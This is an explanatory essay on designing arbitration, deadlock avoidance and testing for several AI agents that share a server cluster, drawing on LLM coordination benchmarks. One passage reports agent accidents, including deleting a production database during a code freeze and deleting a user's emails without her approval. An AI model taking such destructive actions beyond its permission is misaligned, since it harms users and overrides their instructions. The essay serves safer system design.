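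Escalation leaves the agents waiting if nobody answers and the designer has set no default. This can affect more than server 7. If the security agent keeps the capacity record locked while the engineer sleeps, no agent can take any server out of service until morning. The default should therefore specify which locks the agents must release as well as what happens to the server.

### Five philosophers and five forks

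*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests whether language models avoid deadlock when no arbiter prevents it. It uses the dining philosophers problem, a puzzle Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat.

At each step, an agent can take its left or right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. It can observe only its own state and whether the forks beside it are free. After a meal, it releases both forks and is hungry again. A run lasts up to 30 steps. The standard instructions are to avoid deadlock, maximise the group's meals and share them fairly.

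The table shows how often runs ended in deadlock, with 95% intervals for the version in which all five agents act at once. Each figure comes from 20 or 30 runs.

| Agents | Deadlock, acting at once | Deadlock, taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.3% (5–30) | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% (11–47) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (34–74) | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% (48–86) | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59–88) | 0% |
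| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% (74–97) | 0% |

When the agents acted at the same time, every model deadlocked more often than a program that chose its actions at random, although the difference for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. But the random program produced only 0.30 meals per step, while GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok each produced about 0.45.

The agents probably deadlock because copies of one model reason alike. In one run with three copies of GPT-5.2, each decided that a consistent order would help and took its right fork first. Each then held one fork and waited for another. If five agents each chose their first fork at random, all would choose the same side only about 6% of the time (2 × (1/2)<sup>5</sup>).

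The benchmark already had a priority rule that gave a fork to the lowest-numbered philosopher when two reached for it at once. This didn't prevent deadlock, because when every philosopher takes the right fork, no two reach for the same one and the rule never applies. Similarly, a gateway can correctly resolve every conflict over a single server and still leave the agents deadlocked across several servers.

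### What ended the deadlocks

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most. A fairness score of 1 means every philosopher ate equally often.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| One round of messages | 86.7% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 0% | 0.56 | 0.69 |
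| Five rounds of messages before acting | 5% | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Instruction to predict the neighbours' actions | 5% | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Instruction to wait a turn or two at times | 0% | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Stated grabbing rule | 0% | 0.73 | 0.41 |

One round of messages barely helped Gemini, and GPT-5.2's deadlock rate rose from 25% to 65%. The messages arrived a step late, and GPT-5.2 did what it had announced only 29% of the time. Three rounds of discussion before each action worked, but needed four to five times as many calls to the model. Giving agents a memory of the last three or five steps made no measurable difference.

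The grabbing rule required even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. A deadlock requires all five to hold the fork on the same side while waiting for the other. Neighbours 0 and 1 can't both do this because they start on opposite sides, so deadlock is impossible as long as every agent obeys. All 20 runs gave the same throughput and fairness, so they are weak evidence of how reliably agents would obey in more varied situations. Of all the remedies, the rule produced the most meals but shared them least equally. The high fairness score without any remedy is misleading, because a run in which nobody eats counts as perfectly fair.

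Larger groups also deadlocked less. With ten philosophers, the deadlock rate was 10% for Gemini and 16.7% for Llama. This is because a circle of waiting at the round table has to include everyone. On the cluster, two agents are enough to form a circle, so adding agents would not reduce deadlock.

The evidence has several other limits. With zero deadlocks in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 16%. The researchers counted runs without progress as deadlocks even without a circular wait, which explains Claude's 60% deadlock rate when taking turns. In those runs, about 36% of its actions were "wait", and nobody held two forks at any point. The servers would be just as stuck, but the remedy would be different. The researchers tested message rounds beyond the first and the changed instructions only on Gemini, and newer models have since replaced all five models tested.

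### Newer runs

*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), by the same researchers, covers more recent models. The five agents took turns in random order for five rounds, and each model had 30 runs. A meal took three turns, so each agent could eat at most once.

| Model | Deadlock | Average meals per run, out of at most 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 |
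| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 16.7% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.7% | 0.5 |

These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones because the instructions and run lengths differ. There was also no random baseline. The results do show that newer models can still deadlock, even when each can observe what the previous one did.

Mistral-Small rarely deadlocked, but it never produced a meal. It still scored 0.83 on the researchers' combined measure, close to Claude's 0.87, because the measure gave a large bonus for avoiding deadlock. A gateway that refuses every command would do equally well on such a test, so the designer should count completed tasks as well as deadlocks.

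### Agents that collide, correct and collide again

Similar reasoning can cause livelock. Suppose two copies of the reliability agent both start server 9, detect the clash, and both switch to server 10. They make no progress even though neither is waiting.

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents that had to collect eight targets in ten steps without communicating. If both chose the same target, neither got it. With randomness in the model's output switched off, the agents never completed the task. Labelling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because the labels didn't specify which agent should take which target.

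Randomness separates such agents only some of the time. If both choose from eight targets with the same probabilities, they pick different ones at most 7/8 of the time. The limit falls as the targets run out, so the chance of finishing in the minimum of four steps is at most

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 27%.

The researchers solved this by having each agent work out from the shared situation whether a target needed one agent or both, then take the share its role implied. Across tasks that required agents to split up, meet or do both, these agents had a success rate of 99.6%, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict each other. The main tests used copies of one Qwen model, and agents that reason differently may not divide the work the same way. A designer who knows the work in advance can specify the division, for example by assigning the odd-numbered servers to one copy and the even-numbered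 ones to the other.

A fixed order can also end a livelock in which agents keep reacting to each other's changes. Lyu and colleagues rank their agents at launch and notify an agent only of changes made by agents ranked before it. In their example, two agents each set their number to half of the other's. The first updates its number once, the second responds once, and both stop. On ten pairs of conflicting tasks, this scheme was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other, while conventional locking was 1.04 times as fast.

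### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on deadlock | Remaining risk | Unsuitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request everything at once | Prevents it | An agent that needs many things may never find them all free | Agents discover their needs as they work |
| Request things in a fixed order | Prevents it | Long waits for popular things | Agents discover their needs as they work |
| Forced release | Ends it | The same agent may lose every time | The interrupted work can't be undone |
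| Timeout | Ends it | Agents may retry together and deadlock again | Normal waiting times vary widely |
| Random delay before a retry | Makes a repeat less likely | An unlucky agent may wait a long time | Agents pause for long between requests |

Requiring agents to request items in a fixed order would have prevented the deadlock over server 7. If every agent had to lock the capacity record before reserving a server, and reserve servers in numerical order, the security agent would have waited for the record without holding server 7, and the reliability agent could have finished. A fixed order prevents such deadlocks among any number of agents. If agents were waiting for each other in a circle, the one holding the item latest in the order would be waiting for an earlier item. The rule forbids this, because an agent may request only items that come after those it holds.

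The order must cover everything agents can hold and be the same for every agent. "Take your right fork first" fails because it gives each philosopher a different order. If an AI agent discovers halfway through a task that it needs something earlier in the order, it has to release what it holds and start again.

Forced release can waste time. Lyu and colleagues also ran the canary task with conventional locking, where each agent locked everything it read. After about 16 seconds, each agent needed to change something the other had locked. The software cancelled the canary agent's work and restarted it, but the agent then had to wait again for the repair agent. The run took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents ran one after the other.

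The software also has to undo whatever the cancelled agent has already done. In the tools that Lyu and colleagues built, each change first saves the information needed to reverse it. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, have to wait until all earlier-ranked agents have finished. On the cluster, shutting down server 7 is one such action. To avoid starvation, the gateway should count how often it has interrupted each agent and interrupt a different one next time.

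Timeouts need no knowledge of who is waiting for whom, which makes them useful against unregistered waits. But if the security and reliability agents both give up after 60 seconds, release everything and immediately ask again, they can return to the same deadlock. Random delays make this less likely. If an agent spends *w* seconds between its two requests, and each agent waits a random time of up to *D* seconds before retrying, the chance that they overlap again is

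1 − (1 − *w*/*D*)².

Two conventional programs that each need a hundredth of a second between requests overlap only 2% of the time with random delays of up to one second. Two AI agents that each think for 30 seconds between requests overlap 75% of the time with delays of up to a minute. Delays of up to ten minutes reduce this to about 10%. The gateway should choose the random delays itself, since copies of a model may pick similar numbers.

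In ordinary software, fixed rules that prevent deadlock are far more common than planning every request in advance, according to course notes from the University of Virginia. Where operating systems can't rely on such rules, they more often detect the deadlock, stop a program and restart it than plan ahead. The cluster could also use fixed rules, but let only the gateway hold locks, not the agents. When an agent sends a command, the gateway would take the necessary locks in a fixed order, check that the command is still valid, carry it out and release the locks. It would hold them for only milliseconds.

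This arrangement does not prevent starvation, because the gateway could still refuse the cost agent every time. The gateway should record each agent's longest wait and its number of consecutive refusals. Before deployment, the designer can test the limits by keeping the higher-ranked agents busy for a simulated day and checking whether an idle server ever gets shut down.

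## A worked example of choosing and testing a scheme

The server cluster needs several arbitration rules because its commands differ in how much harm a wrong or late decision can do. Five questions help the designer choose a rule for each class of command.

| Question | How the answer affects the choice |
|---|---|
| Can someone undo the command? | If not, a person should usually decide |
| How long may the decision take? | A limit of seconds rules out a person and often a language model |
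| Do the agents judge the same question or pursue different goals? | A majority suggests the right answer only when they judge the same question |
| Are their errors independent? | If not, extra voters add little |
| Is there a safe default? | If so, a slow rule is acceptable. If not, the rule must always produce an answer in time |

### Judging whether a command is reversible

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts AI agents' actions into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have in each. The last column applies these classes to the cluster.

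| Class | Suggested policy | Example on the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Act | Read the load figures |
| R1, restorable | Act, then notify | Change an internal setting after saving the old one |
| R2, compensable at a known cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Start a server |
| R3, hard to recover | Ask each time | Isolate a server |
| R4, irreversible | Never act alone | Delete the only copy of a file |

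An action counts as restorable only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can write it back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change.

Even then, an undo can do damage. In one of their tests, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the later change every time, while merging the two versions preserved it. A test of an undo command should therefore check that the mistake is gone and later work remains.

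The classes also depend on judgement. Sufi rated 148 tools with AI assistance. Only 75 of the ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were stricter. The designer should write down the reason for each class so that others can challenge it.

Deciding by reversibility alone would send too many decisions to people. Waghmare and Sufi tested a policy that requires approval for actions rated R2 or above, with an extra check on data leaving the system, on 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack. The policy would have triggered 1,904 approval requests. Of the 770 runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without one.

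### A different rule for each class of command

Suppose all three agents run on the same model, so their errors are probably not independent. The other answers differ from class to class.

| | Isolate a server | Add or remove capacity | Delete data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, but failed requests stay failed | Yes, at a known cost, unless a shutdown erases evidence | Only from a complete backup |
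| Time available | Seconds to minutes | Minutes | Usually days |
| Same question? | No, only the security agent looks for intruders | No, but each goal implies a number of servers | No |
| Safe default | Send no new traffic for a few minutes | Keep the servers running | Keep the data |
| Rule | Fixed priority, security first | Largest request, up to a ceiling | Escalation to a person |

**Isolating a server.** The security agent ranks first if an intrusion is confirmed, or if the remaining servers can carry the traffic with 100 requests a second to spare. It may isolate up to two servers without a person's approval. For an unconfirmed alarm without that spare capacity, the gateway starts the timed escalation sequence described earlier.

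This departs from the R3 policy of asking every time, because an intruder can do a lot of damage before an engineer wakes up. Voting would let the cost and reliability agents help decide a question they have not investigated. A lead agent would add delay and another part that can fail, and it is unnecessary because the company already knows which agent should decide. Layering is useful for the immediate response, so a simple detector stops new traffic to the server while the security agent investigates. The detector's evidence is too weak for it to isolate servers alone.

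When adding or removing capacity, the gateway uses the largest of the agents' minimum requests, as suggested earlier. The Kubernetes Horizontal Pod Autoscaler, which adjusts the number of copies of a program, works similarly. According to Google Cloud, it calculates a size from each measurement and picks the largest. If a measurement is missing, the autoscaler can still add capacity but does not remove any.

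This rule has two weaknesses. The cost agent's number will almost never be the largest, so that agent would have almost no influence, and the rule would always adopt the number from a reliability agent that exaggerates. The company therefore sets a ceiling of 12 servers, which only a person can raise, and the cost agent chooses which server to stop when the cluster has one too many.

The gateway also needs to wait before it removes a server. Kubernetes' *KEP-853* gives a default of 300 seconds, over which the autoscaler collects recommendations before using the largest. That is too short here because a new server takes five minutes to start and its effect might take another minute to appear in the load figures, so seven minutes would be safer. The arbiter built by Natanzi and Tang, with a wait chosen in the same way, cut the average swing in the shared capacity limit from 8.4 to 0.4 resource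 blocks (units of radio capacity).

Fixed priority would apply the top agent's number even when another agent needs more servers. Averaging the agents' numbers could leave too few servers for the traffic. A lead agent would add little to a simple calculation, and people should not have to approve a new server count every time traffic changes. A layered override could work, but the designer would have to tune its duration to an agent's response time.

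*Revisable by Design* (2026) lists deleting unique data without a backup as an example of an irreversible action. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes several such accidents. One agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, and another wiped a user's home directory after getting its location wrong. A third deleted a user's emails, apparently after it summarised its conversation and lost her instruction to wait for approval.

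On the cluster, agents may move data to a holding area for 30 days, but only a person can approve its final erasure. The gateway blocks the move unless it has confirmed that the copy is complete. A request to erase data must list the exact data, and any agent can object before the request reaches the engineer.

Fixed priority, layering and a designated authority would all let one mistaken agent destroy the data. A unanimous vote would be safer, but three agents running on the same model can make the same mistake. Waiting for a person to decide usually only means storing the data for longer. But a legal request for erasure may have a deadline, so the gateway should pass it to a second person well before the deadline.

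### Server 7 minute by minute

Suppose the cluster has eight servers, each able to handle 100 requests a second. At 02:00, traffic is 670 requests a second and growing by 4 each minute. Server 7 handles only 10 of these, while the other seven are near their limits. A detector then reports an unfamiliar login on server 7.

Belter and Głąbowski list five possible responses to a command: accept, modify, delay, reject or roll back. The gateway uses several of them.

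| Time | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | The detector reports the login | The gateway stops new traffic to server 7, blocks its shutdown, asks the engineer and starts server 9 |
| 02:00:05 | The cost agent asks to shut down server 7 | Delay, until a person closes the incident |
| 02:00:20 | The reliability agent asks to send server 7 more traffic | Modify: the traffic will go to server 9 |
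| 02:01:30 | The security agent asks to isolate server 7 | Delay: the other servers have room for only 24 more requests a second |
| 02:05:00 | Server 9 is ready, and the engineer has not answered | Accept: the gateway isolates server 7 and leaves it running |
| 02:12:00 | The engineer finds that the login belongs to a contractor testing security | Roll back: the gateway reconnects server 7 |
| 02:40:00 | Traffic has stayed below 700 requests a second for seven minutes | Accept: the cost agent may stop one server and chooses server 7 |

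At 02:05, traffic is 690 requests a second and the eight servers other than server 7 can handle 800, so isolating it leaves 110 to spare, above the required 100. The gateway would have isolated server 7 then even if the security agent had crashed, because the escalation sequence doesn't depend on the agent's command.

The cost agent waits 40 minutes, but the delay only uses some extra server time. Its original command cannot take effect after the wait because it was based on a state that is now out of date. The gateway keeps the request as a reminder and prompts the agent for a new command once the cluster has a spare server.

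The example is fairly easy because traffic grows slowly. If traffic grew by 20 requests per second every minute, the other servers would be full after two minutes. The gateway would then have to send the excess to server 7, because the company's priority order for an unconfirmed alarm ranks reliability first.

A confirmed intrusion would change the order. The gateway would then isolate server 7 at 02:01:30, even if traffic began to grow at the faster rate. By the time server 9 was ready, traffic would be 746 requests a second and capacity only 700, so about 6% of requests would fail. The company should decide in advance whether to accept that loss.

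### The S5-SHB smart home

*S5-SHB Agent*, published in March 2026, describes a system that combines several rules in sequence. Ten software agents, including ones for safety, health, security, energy and climate, manage a simulated home. When two of them send different commands to one device, the system works through four stages until one resolves the conflict.

| Stage | How it decides | What it adds | How it can fail |
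|---|---|---|---|
| Safety override | The Safety Agent always wins | A quick, predictable choice | A mistaken Safety Agent also wins |
| Language-model arbiter | A model considers the commands, sensor readings, residents' preferences and priorities | Judgement about the situation | It can be slow, misled or confidently wrong |
| Past performance | A formula combines each agent's record with its priority | A choice when the arbiter fails | The record may not measure good decisions |
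| Fixed priority | The agent with the higher priority wins | A simple last resort | The order may not suit the situation |

The later stages help when the language model gives no answer, but they don't check the answers it gives, so a wrong but valid decision from the arbiter takes effect without reaching the scoring formula. The Safety Agent is also a language model, so the override protects its decisions without making them more reliable.

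The home also has simple device-level rules that respond to smoke, gas and flooding without waiting for any agent. These rules are a better model for the cluster than the unconditional override. The detector's block on new traffic to server 7 works in much the same way.

The score in the third stage is

*S* = 0.6 × *a* × (1 − 0.5*c*) + 0.4*π*,

where *a* is the share of the agent's past decisions that the system accepted, *c* is its conflict rate and *π* is its priority. Suppose the system has accepted every decision from two agents. The Security Agent has a priority of 0.8 and a conflict rate of 50%, so it scores 0.77. The Energy Agent has a priority of 0.6 and no conflicts, so it scores 0.84 and wins. An agent whose job is to intervene could therefore lose because it does that job.

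Even the last stage can produce a tie, because residents can adjust some priorities with sliders. As the comfort slider moves from 0 to 1, the Energy Agent's priority falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and the Climate Agent's rises from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.75 both priorities are 0.55, and the formula does not specify a winner.

The tests covered four Gemini models, with and without seven injected faults, such as a gas leak and an intrusion. Each session had 30 decision cycles and 16 simulated devices. In ten further sessions, the system accepted all 3,916 decisions. The Safety Agent made 27 decisions without faults and 50 with them, which suggests that it detected at least some of the faults.

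These results provide little evidence of how well the arbitration works. The paper reports that the system resolved every conflict, but a sequence that ends with fixed priority will almost always pick some winner. It doesn't report how many conflicts each stage settled or how often the choice was right. The researchers also didn't test a faulty Safety Agent or compare the four stages with fixed priority alone. All the tests with language models used one provider and a fixed schedule of faults.

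### The test plan

The cluster's scheme needs tests that its designer expects to be difficult. Each test below runs on a copy of the cluster, starts from the conflict over server 7, and adds one fault. The tests extend the removal test with faults in timing and demand.

| Fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Silence the security agent | The gateway still isolates server 7 at 02:05 |
| Silence the reliability agent | The gateway can add servers from the load figures, but removes none |
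| Silence the cost agent | Spending may rise, but never above the ceiling |
| Make the reliability agent request 20 servers constantly | The cluster stops at 12 and alerts the engineer |
| Make the security agent request isolation constantly | It isolates at most two servers without approval |
| Delay the cost agent's shutdown command by ten minutes | The device refuses it because the server's state has changed |
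| Stop the gateway | Servers keep running, and no shutdown or deletion takes effect |
| Leave the engineer unavailable | The gateway isolates server 7 on time, and no data is erased |

The designer should then test plausible combinations of faults. For example, if server 9 doesn't start and nobody answers, the gateway should still isolate server 7 after 15 minutes. The engineer should also be able to isolate server 7 through the emergency route when the gateway is stopped.

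Each test should include at least two traffic peaks. Natanzi and Tang used two because a single swing after start-up might have been a one-off. Without their arbiter, the shared capacity limit moved again during the second peak in three of five runs.

The designer should record the following for every run:

- **Time to decision**, including the longest as well as the average.
- **Deadlocks**, together with the number of tasks completed.
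- **Reversals**, such as starting a server and stopping it again within ten minutes.
- **Share of commands overruled**, for each agent and each reason.
- **Longest run of refusals**, because an average can hide starvation. In the doorway test by Chen and colleagues, 69% of agents had at least eight failed moves in a row under joint rejection, compared with 4% to 8% under the other rules.
- **Final state of the servers**, compared with the state the designer wanted. In the canary case measured by Lyu and colleagues, both agents reported success and the result was still wrong.

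An agent or intruder might also alter the log. Chen and colleagues tested a log in which each entry contains a code calculated from the one before. When they kept a separate copy of the final code, their checker detected all 1,332 deletions and other changes they made. Without that copy, it accepted all 144 logs whose last entries were missing. The company should therefore store the final code somewhere the agents can't change it.

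### How many runs to do

A few successful runs are weak evidence that a failure is rare. If a scheme deadlocks with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of *n* runs without a deadlock is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* = 14% and *n* = 20, this is about 5%. After 20 clean runs, the designer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 14%. The 16% given earlier for the dining philosophers is slightly higher because it comes from a two-sided interval.

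To find the number of runs in advance, the designer sets the chance to 5% and solves for *n*:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

Quality Digest gives the same formula for testing manufactured goods, where 59 samples without a defect are needed for 95% confidence that at least 95% of the goods are sound. For the same confidence that at least 99% are sound, Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives 299 samples.

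| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 14% | 20 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, *n* clean runs rule out rates above roughly 3/*n*. O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* notes that this rule requires independent events with a constant probability. Repeating one prompt with randomness switched off may produce almost the same run 299 times, so the designer should vary the traffic, the order of messages and the agents' response times.

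Only runs in which the conflict occurs count, so if one run in four produces it, the designer needs about 1,200 runs to get 299 that count. Each type of conflict also needs its own tests, because success with one doesn't rule out deadlock in another.

At 15 minutes a run, 299 runs take about 75 hours on one copy of the cluster, or 7.5 hours on ten copies. One deadlock raises the requirement to 473 runs if the designer allowed for one failure in advance. If the team repairs the scheme after the deadlock, it should restart the count from zero.

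Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often the conflict occurs. With ten conflicts an hour, a 1% deadlock rate would mean more than two deadlocks a day. That may be tolerable if the gateway detects and ends them within seconds. For commands that erase data, even a 0.1% error rate may be too high, so checks enforced by the gateway matter more than many successful tests.

### Which changes call for a retest

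A new model version needs a full retest because it may respond differently to the same conflict. The designer should fix the version where the provider allows it, so that the model doesn't change without notice. Small changes to the instructions can matter just as much. Hasan and BusiReddyGari found that Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in every run with a minimal prompt that stated no goal, but in none with a prompt that gave a suitable order for taking the forks.

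| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version, prompt or method of summarising | Every conflict involving that agent |
| More agents, or a new way for them to communicate | Deadlock, livelock and starvation |
| New tool or permission | The list of possible conflicts, then the affected tests |
| Slower servers, models or networks | Waiting times, deadlines and all timing faults |
| New gateway code | The whole test plan |

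Software can catch some of these changes before a test starts. Natanzi and Tang's test program will not run the arbiter if its minimum wait is shorter than the estimated delay in the control loop. The gateway could make the same check whenever it starts. If server start-up time rises to eight minutes, the seven-minute wait is too short, and the gateway should stop removing servers until someone sets a longer wait.
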